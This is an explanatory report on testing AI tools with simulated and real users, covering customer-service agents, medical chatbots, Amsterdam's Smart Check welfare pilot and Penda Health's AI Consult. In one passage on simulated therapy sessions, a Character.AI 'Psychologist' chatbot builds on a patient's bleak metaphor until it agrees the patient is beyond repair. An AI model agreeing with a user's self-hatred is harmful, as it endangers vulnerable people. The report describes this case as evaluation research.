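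Simulated users are fast and let developers test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal person without putting anyone at risk. They often need no personal data, although some teams base them on health records or interviews. Simulated users may save less money than teams expect. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues paid 1,298 UK adults £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, to try medical chatbots. But collecting the data took nearly eight weeks, and doctors or social workers would have cost far more.

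### AI personas for government messages

In January 2021, the UK government published a poster telling people to stay at home. It showed women teaching, cleaning and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa. The government withdrew it within days. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, cites the poster as an example of the mistakes that GovTech's tool, Echo, should help officials catch. An official pastes in a draft, and AI personas of different kinds of Singaporeans generate reactions to it. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups.

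GovTech tried Echo on a sample announcement of $2 billion in extra subsidies for raising low wages. The small-business owner persona generated objections about costs, regulation and staffing. The "critical intellectual" persona generated a question about what would change once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording might deal with the business owner's objections, but the question about funding concerns the policy itself.

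GovTech Singapore warns that the personas don't represent public opinion and that their reactions are hypotheses to check. It wants officials to run better focus groups, not fewer. This caution is sensible because the business owner's objections reflected concerns that employers had already raised in earlier focus groups. Echo can remind an official of a known complaint, and it could let one agency reuse what another has learned. It is less likely to produce an objection that no participant made, and the personas may also leave out people who weren't invited to a focus group.

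Echo's task is also easier than simulating a user of an AI tool. Echo reacts to a finished text, whereas a simulated user has to hold a conversation, decide what to reveal and act on the tool's advice.

### When real people take the same test

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated and real users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an item to an online shop. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should and the customer gets the required information. The agent ran on GPT-4o throughout.

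The researchers first changed only the LLM that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0 percent of 115 tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a stage gate required 70 percent, the agent would fail with the older model as the customer and pass with the newer one. The newer model may have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference.

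The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had completed in all five, so the average simulated success rate was 50 percent. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2 percent, which looks like a close match.

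But the average combines errors in opposite directions. Simulated users understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks (0 percent, compared with 30.8 percent with Americans) and overstated it on moderately difficult tasks (60 percent, compared with 39.0 percent). Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because an agent that completes a task one time in five still has a 33 percent chance of failing it five times in a row. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap on moderately difficult tasks.

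To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues average the size of the gap and ignore its direction:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| h_i - s_i \right|$$

Here *h_i* and *s_i* are the success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level *i*, and *w_i* is the share of human conversations at that level. For the Americans, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. It was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English.

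| Group | Agent's success rate | Gap from simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded at 52.1 percent of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 33.4 percent for AAVE speakers, though the second group had only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the AAVE speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were white, so the study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference.

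The differences between countries are less reliable. A group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so chance would produce a gap of roughly 5 points even with a perfect simulator. The difference between Kenya's 15.6 and Nigeria's 17.6 is therefore weak evidence that the two countries differ.

A developer who tested only with the standard simulated customer would have seen a single success rate and no sign that the agent served some people worse. Telling the LLM to write like an AAVE speaker may not fix this. Seshadri and colleagues cite research in which such instructions often failed to make models more representative or relied on harmful stereotypes.

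Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 49 percent of the simulated conversations and 24 percent of the human ones. In most of the human conversations, the user had misunderstood or left out part of the task. A team working from the simulations might improve the agent's accuracy when it should be making the agent better at handling confused customers. The study may somewhat overstate how often human users make mistakes, because participants were following written instructions for an imaginary purchase, and people returning something they bought themselves are less likely to forget what they want.

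### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers had 451 people and 31 simulators attempt the same 165 shop and airline tasks, then scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in six respects. The people took part in three separate batches, so they could also score how closely people matched one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people.

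| Match with people in | Best simulator | Another batch of people |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give at once | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| How they express doubt and ask for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| How they react when things go wrong | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| How they rate the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Which tasks succeed | 88.1 | 91.9 |

Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the difference between 76.0 and 92.7. The simulator came much closer on which tasks succeed, where even two batches of people don't match perfectly. This simulator is therefore more useful for learning which tasks cause trouble than for learning whether customers will be satisfied.

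The agent's overall success rate was still higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people. It completed up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulated users, compared with 63.6 percent with people. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulations as an "easy mode". When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, so the agent rarely had to ask. Real customers were more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake.

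Simulated users also gave overly generous ratings. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale. An agency that had an LLM complete the questionnaire instead of its panel would probably get even more flattering answers than a polite panel gives.

More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specifically for role-play or human-like conversation scored lower than the best general ones. Changing the instructions doesn't reliably help either. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the simulated users to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their own findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in task success grew from 18 to 29 points. They tried this on only 50 tasks with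 one model, so other instructions may work better.

### The Oxford trial

In customer service, a simulated user that is too helpful might inflate a success rate by 14 points. The error can be larger in medicine, where patients may not know which facts matter.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave each participant a written scenario, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with an LLM in place of each participant.

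| | Models alone | Simulated participants with models | Real participants with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used chatbots, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A hospital that had tested the chatbots without users would have expected them to help.

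The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and only 7 of them added more symptoms later. When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, it often mentioned wrong ones too, and participants were poor at telling them apart. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

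The simulated participants reproduced some of the difficulty of naming a condition but almost none of the difficulty of choosing an action. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none.

They were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would struggle with. When simulated participants did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing an action, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better. For naming a condition, there was no relationship between simulated and real performance. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a more elaborate simulated patient might have done better. Still, these simulations would have given a developer little help in deciding which scenarios needed work.

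In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, the senior researcher Adam Mahdi compares tests with diverse, real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The three models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. That could help people a great deal or widen the gap between the models' own scores and their users' results. The later study by Zhou and colleagues shows that simulated users still differ from real ones when the agent and many of the simulators are newer, but it can't settle which outcome to expect in medicine.

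### What simulated patients are good at finding

The case for simulated users is stronger when testers use them to look for faults. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that interviews patients with depression and recommends an antidepressant. They created 60 medical profiles from real health records and had an LLM express the same facts in different ways. For example, a patient with good health literacy might say, "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily," while one with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill" for nerves.

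The tool matches each thing a patient says to a standard medical term and passes on only its top match. That match was correct for 81.9 percent of the facts from patients with proficient health literacy, 69.6 percent from those in the middle and 47.6 percent from those with limited literacy. Recommendations also got worse as literacy fell. Since the medical facts were the same, the difference must have come from how patients expressed them.

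The fault is plausible and the developers can fix it. Nobody could tell from "my morning pill" which drug a patient takes, so the tool should ask to see the packet. The size of the gap is much less certain. Two annotators, one of them a nurse, checked the conversations, but nobody compared them with real patients' conversations. The simulator and the tool also ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so the tool may have understood the simulated patients more easily than it would real ones.

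Steenstra and colleagues looked for a fault that builds up over a conversation. They ran 369 therapy sessions between their simulated patients and several chatbots, including a popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. In some sessions, a patient described their life through a bleak metaphor, and the character developed the metaphor instead of questioning it. By the end of one session, it agreed that the patient was beyond repair. A test that scored each reply separately could easily miss this because many of the replies sounded sympathetic.

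Nine clinicians and students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5. They liked how well the patients' behaviour fitted their histories, but one compared a patient's speech to "a dramatic Disney movie". Realism matters less than usual when testing whether a chatbot will agree with a patient's self-hatred, because agreeing with even an unrealistic patient shows that it can make this mistake. Developers should find out why it did so before a real patient uses it.

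However, the simulated frequencies of harm are implausible. For comparison, the researchers had simulated patients read an official booklet about drinking, and 4 of the 30 died by suicide within about a month, a far higher rate than any real group of readers would plausibly have. The booklet also led to 489 harmful events in total, compared with 217 for ordinary ChatGPT, so a health service that took these numbers literally would withdraw the booklet and recommend the chatbot.

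The researchers showed a dashboard of the results to nine reviewers: three mental health professionals, two engineers, two safety testers and two policy experts. Several were sceptical of the simulated patients until the researchers explained how they had validated them. One safety tester then said, "I take out everything I said." These reactions come from interviews, and nobody measured trust before and after the explanation.

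The reviewers were right to ask about validation, but part of the validation was circular. The researchers gave each simulated patient a hopelessness score, had it fill in a standard questionnaire about hopelessness, and found that the results matched the assigned scores almost perfectly. This shows that the LLM followed its instructions, but it doesn't show that real patients with the same score would behave the same way. A clear explanation of the validation can therefore raise trust more than the evidence justifies. The reviewers also wanted to know how human counsellors would have done with the same patients, which the dashboard couldn't show. Steenstra and colleagues say that passing their tests isn't enough to prove that a chatbot is safe for people.

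### Dividing the work

Simulated users are most useful before a panel meets. A city with a benefits chatbot could run 2,000 simulated conversations overnight, varying the household types, writing styles and hidden facts, and have staff read the ones that went wrong. Staff can check the chatbot's advice against the benefit rules, so they can confirm many faults without knowing how realistic the simulated user was. The city could then fix those faults and save the panel's time for problems that only people reveal.

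Simulated users can also suggest which groups a panel should include. DART's researchers found only three people who seldom went online. If simulated conversations in short, vague messages often fail, that is a reason to recruit more such people. Simulated users shouldn't be counted in their place, because an LLM's idea of an inexperienced user may be a stereotype.

The city needs to test the chatbot with real people to estimate how often it will succeed, because running more simulated conversations wouldn't correct the simulator's bias. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many versions of a tool, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. About 400 conversations, each with a different person, would give a success rate to within 5 percentage points.

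Simulated people also can't give consent or make a decision legitimate. Unlike a persona, a benefit claimant has her own records and income at stake, and she can refuse to let a city use those records or argue that the tool shouldn't exist. Even a persona based on a real interview can't speak for the person interviewed, who may have been talking about something else and may since have changed her mind. If a city reports that 18 of 20 participants supported its tool, it should also report how many of the participants were simulated.

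## What do live pilots reveal that earlier tests missed?

After years of development, Amsterdam ran a live pilot of Smart Check in 2023 and then abandoned the tool. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, put a tool called AI Consult into daily use and found that clinicians often ignored its good advice. Earlier, cheaper tests could have revealed some of the problems in both places, but others depended on how people behave once a tool is part of their job.

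### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Officials expected the tool to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They also wanted to avoid repeating the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

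The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so staff can see what raised a score. The model's 15 features included an applicant's previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. If past investigators had been quicker to find fault with some groups, the model could learn to do the same.

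### What the Participation Council changed

In autumn 2021, the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's objections. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud, and that the city used too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. In their letter, they put fraud at around 3 percent of applications. This roughly fits the city's own figures. If staff flag 7 percent of applications and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, the total is less than 3.5 percent.

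The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Officials also saw harm in the existing process. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said fruitless investigations could mean the city had "wrongly harassed people". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the whole council would ever have supported the tool, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

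openresearch.amsterdam describes the council's role as crucial. The members did change the design, which is more than many panels achieve, but they had no power over the question they cared about most. Elected city councillors had little more. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month in which officials planned to start it.

No pilot could have settled the council's objection about personal data, because even a perfectly accurate tool would have had to process every applicant's records to find the few with a problem.

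### Two fairness measures with opposite verdicts

After experts had re-examined the applications that the model flagged in its consequence-free test of May 2022, the city compared groups using this measure:

$$\frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

The model was biased by this measure. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women.

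Other measures can lead to a different conclusion. Lighthouse Reports published the percentages below for the original model, and the counts are calculated from them.

| For every 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
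| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off by the city's measure, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Both are true because the model flagged far more non-Dutch applicants, and experts or past investigators had judged that a larger share of them needed investigation (60 percent, compared with 47 percent). Those judgements may be biased. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the "correct" flags were mistakes, and the 33.33 percent figure is too low.

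If a tool makes mistakes, the first two percentages can both be equal across groups only if the tool flags the same share of each group. Developers who equalise one will therefore usually leave the other unequal.

The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. Its measure is also easier to calculate, because testers only have to check the flagged applications, while the last row of the table also requires them to know how many of the unflagged applications deserved investigation.

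However, the city measured the gap across all applicants, which made it look small. That gap was 4 percentage points, but the gap among people who needed no investigation was 18 points. A resident who had filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the second figure.

The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a tool. The caseworkers' errors fell more on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

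### Correcting the bias

The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which means making some cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 45 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants are labeled "investigation worthy". If each of the 45 counts as 1.17 cases and each of the 60 as 0.875, both groups have about 52.5. The developers then make the remaining Western cases count for less and the remaining non-Western cases count for more. After retraining, features common among non-Western applicants raise the score less.

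After this change, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the earlier data at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting could also leave bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

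### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023, although the city's own pages list an April start. The city had prepared training and written instructions to keep staff from trusting the tool too much.

In the live pilot, the tool was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose instead of falling, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the tool as no more effective than the caseworkers.

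The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the tool appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to say which account is right, partly because sources disagree about whether the tool was compared with the old method. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the tool. Lighthouse Reports says the tool fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare them.

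"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the findings on bias. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 11 percent of 800 women and 9 percent of 800 men. Chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 3 points, so this 2-point gap would be weak evidence of bias. If the error rates were three times as high, at 33 and 27 percent, the gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

The direction of the bias could also reflect how staff judged the flags, since they decided which ones were wrong and the bias matched the caseworkers' own pattern. If staff were more inclined to clear women and Dutch applicants, more of the flags on those groups would count as mistakes, even if the tool had treated everyone alike.

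De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have quadrupled the number of applications. Under the 10 percent assumption, that would have halved the margin of error to about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a 2-point gap. It would also have exposed about 480 more people to the risk of a needless investigation.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. De Zwart had advised the same earlier that month. He also argued that the city hadn't shown that it needed the tool enough to justify the risk.

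Stopping Smart Check also had a downside, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with problems such as the rising cost of living. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

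### Readers who agreed more and more

Smart Check's pilot mainly tested the tool's flags. FAMOS, a dashboard made by the company Newton's Tree, monitors the outputs of a hospital's AI products and the quality of their input data. It also tracks how often staff agree with the outputs. Rising agreement can be a sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it.

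In the AI Airlock, Newton's Tree tested FAMOS with AI products that read chest X-rays. Four readers in Leeds and four in Glasgow reviewed images from their hospitals' archives, so no patient's care depended on the result. The test covered 180 reports, according to the MHRA. Agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow.

MHRA calls this a pattern of over-reliance in its summary, but in its detailed account it says only that the trend "may suggest" automation bias. The second wording is safer because the test can't separate the effects of tiredness and inexperience. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions took place at night or early in the morning. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, all working office hours. A single reader could also have caused much of the trend, and the results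 were interim, from a study that planned to include close to 3,000 patients.

Agreement with the AI may rise because trainees have learned that it is usually right. To tell this learning from over-reliance, testers need to know whether readers also agreed more often when the AI was wrong.

Still, a one-day panel would have missed the trend. FAMOS detected it without a live pilot because the same people used the AI repeatedly, in conditions close to those of their normal work.

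### AI Consult and the clinicians who didn't ask

At Penda Health, clinical officers see most patients without a doctor. They train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, added a button to the electronic record that clinicians could press to get an LLM's comments on the case.

Penda's quality team checked 100 of these responses, found none harmful, and rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.5 percent of clinicians' ratings were also positive.

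But those ratings came only from clinicians who had asked for help. Over eight months, clinicians used the tool in 21.7 percent of 258,106 visits, and monthly use rose from 4 to 47 percent. In interviews, they said they often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help. Obong’o and colleagues recommend alternatives that clinicians don't have to request.

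The second version of Penda's tool, from January 2025, checks the record in the background as the clinician types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to follow it.

Tests before the launch led to fixes for several faults in this design. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. At first, the tool gave its advice only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was embarrassed to change it.

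Other problems appeared only in daily work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda's staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool had slowed down because so many people were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the advice came too late, and many clinicians saw red alerts but changed nothing.

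Penda could measure this because half of its clinicians had the tool while it ran hidden for the other half. It tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40 percent among the others.

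Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in the group that had it.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

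Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for active coaching. Coaching probably helped, but Penda was also improving the software and its prompts during the first month, so the study can't isolate the effect of coaching. The first month's reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors could be due to chance, and their margins of error overlap with those of the later reductions. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and helped analyse it.

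A more basic problem is that the physicians saw only the written records. If the tool prompts a clinician to write down a question she had always asked, her record improves without any change in her patient's care.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

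Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0 percent in the group without it. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. In Kawangware, for example, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, compared with 90 of 675 in Pipeline. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

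The trial makes a large short-term benefit from AI Consult unlikely. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent.

Expert reviewers did find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan more often in notes written with the tool. Someone who saw only this result or the earlier study could easily have expected more patients to recover.

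One explanation is that clinicians still didn't follow much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 percent. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so it may better reflect what an organisation gets from simply switching it on.

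The groups may also have been too similar. The earlier study ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began four days later with a new random allocation, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably been using it the week before. Korom and colleagues found that, among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert gradually fell from 45 to 35 percent. If these clinicians had learned better habits, those who lost the tool would have kept some of the benefit. Or they might have learned only to write notes that didn't trigger an alert.

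Fourteen days of follow-up is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, and if she had, he might have seemed fine two weeks later. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but it is a good reason to follow some patients for longer.

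### Which problems needed a live pilot?

Several problems at Amsterdam and Penda came to light in live use but didn't depend on it.

| Problem | Could an earlier test have found it? |
|---|---|
| Smart Check flagged too many people | Yes, by counting its flags on ordinary applications and comparing them with the usual 7 percent |
| Its bias changed direction after reweighting | Probably, by running the new version on new applications with the flags hidden |
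| It wrongly flagged parents more often | Yes, by including parents among the groups to check |
| AI Consult slowed down | Yes, with a load test at the expected number of users |
| Clinicians wrote notes after the patient had left | Yes, by watching them work before designing the tool |
| Clinicians ignored sound alerts | Only in part, because people may pay more attention in a test |
| Clinicians changed their habits after weeks with the tool | Only with repeated use in realistic conditions |
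| Better notes didn't clearly help patients | No, because patients have to receive the care first |

The result in the first row probably comes from the wrong base rate in the training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city's threshold was too low and that raising it would have easily solved this part of the problem. The reversal in the bias is harder to explain, but the city discovered it without anyone having to face an investigation.

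The last three rows differ because the tool's advice has to reach someone who can act on it, which doesn't happen in a silent run.

A live pilot also needs a comparison group, or it may expose people to harm without showing what difference the tool makes. Penda hid the tool from half its clinicians, so it could see that the first alerts were changing very little. Amsterdam could have done something similar by hiding the tool's flags on a random half of applications and letting caseworkers decide those as before. That would have halved the number of applicants exposed to the tool and let the city compare it directly with its own staff.

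## How can real data inform the tests without being released?

A city may test on synthetic data because it isn't allowed to share its benefit records or because it has no records yet. A city with records can still run a tester's code on them and hand over the totals. Without records, it has to borrow data, make assumptions or collect something new, and it will learn less from the tests. "We can't get the data" can describe either situation, so testers should find out which one they are in before they generate anything.

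### Sending the test to the data

When the records exist, the tester can write the test and the organisation that holds the records can run it:

1. The holder describes its data, including the fields, the possible values and how it records missing answers.
2. The tester writes the code and tries it on synthetic records with the same fields. Low-fidelity data are good enough for this.
3. Both sides agree on the version of the tool and on which totals will come back.
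4. The holder runs the code on the real records.
5. Someone checks that the totals don't identify anyone, and the holder sends them to the tester.

The fifth step matters because a total can describe one person, such as the only flagged applicant under 30 in a small town.

Lighthouse Reports used this approach to audit Smart Check. Amsterdam released its code and several versions of the model, then ran the journalists' analyses on applicants' records itself and returned tables of the results. Each table counted the people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly left alone and wrongly left alone. The tables split applicants in eight ways: by gender, by whether they were under 30, 40 or 50, by Dutch and by Western citizenship, and by full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered three datasets (the training and test data, the consequence-free test and the live pilot) and the model before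 and after reweighting.

Asking for counts was a good choice because the city judged fairness by one measure, but anyone with the four counts can calculate the others, including those that made Smart Check look worse. The journalists also had the model, so they could test it without real records by building a hypothetical applicant and seeing how it scored, as the Pulitzer Center story describes.

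The weakness of this approach is that testers must trust the numbers they receive. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have sent wrong or invented numbers, though the journalists saw no sign of it and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. Testers can check that the counts add up to the same totals however the table splits the applicants. For example, the total for men and women should equal the total for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, unless some records lack a field. This catches careless mistakes, but someone deliberately falsifying the numbers could make the totals match.

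Amsterdam also had trouble reproducing its own analysis. When it reran parts of the work, it couldn't recreate the split between training and test cases. If training cases end up in the test set, the results will make the model look better than it is. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. An agency can avoid most of these problems by saving a list of the case numbers in each set, the exact model and the code before the first test.

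The work was slow, but Lighthouse Reports thinks such arrangements could become a template for auditing public algorithms.

### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a permanent version of the same idea. It is a computer system in which approved people can analyse sensitive records without taking them away. Some environments let researchers work directly with the records, while OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built for family doctors' records in England, lets them run analyses without ever seeing the records.

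According to the Bennett Institute (2025), researchers develop their code on randomly generated dummy data, then submit the code to a platform that runs it inside the data centres that already hold the records. Researchers see tables and graphs, which at least two trained people check before release. Removing patients' names wouldn't protect them enough, because anyone who knows a few public facts about a celebrity could search for a matching record.

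The Bennett Institute argues that dummy data also discourage researchers from changing their analysis halfway through a study. This helps testers avoid overfitting to reused cases. OpenSAFELY publicly logs every run on real records, so an outsider could see how many versions a developer had tried.

OpenSAFELY covered only COVID-19 research until 2026, when it began accepting applications for other health research, according to the University of Oxford. But in January 2026, researchers lost access to one of its two main sources of records while the supplier and NHS England settled the funding. The platform also suits some tools better than others. A small model can be sent as code to run in the secure centre where the records are held, but a tool that sends its text to a commercial LLM on outside servers would take the records out of the centre.

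*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compares commercial AI products that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, so that human graders can concentrate on patients who may have it. The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight sent their software to a secure server, where it ran on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in North East London. The researchers stored the human graders' verdicts separately, and none of the products had trained on these images.

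The products caught between 83.7 and 98.7 percent of cases that needed a referral. They differed far more on healthy eyes, wrongly flagging between 4.3 and 61.4 percent of them. A clinic that compared products only on how much disease they caught could have bought one that sends six in ten healthy patients to a human grader. Some of these false alarms may have been real disease. A second grader checked only 10 percent of the cases in which the first had found none, so if the software detected disease that the first grader had missed, the study would usually have counted it as a false alarm.

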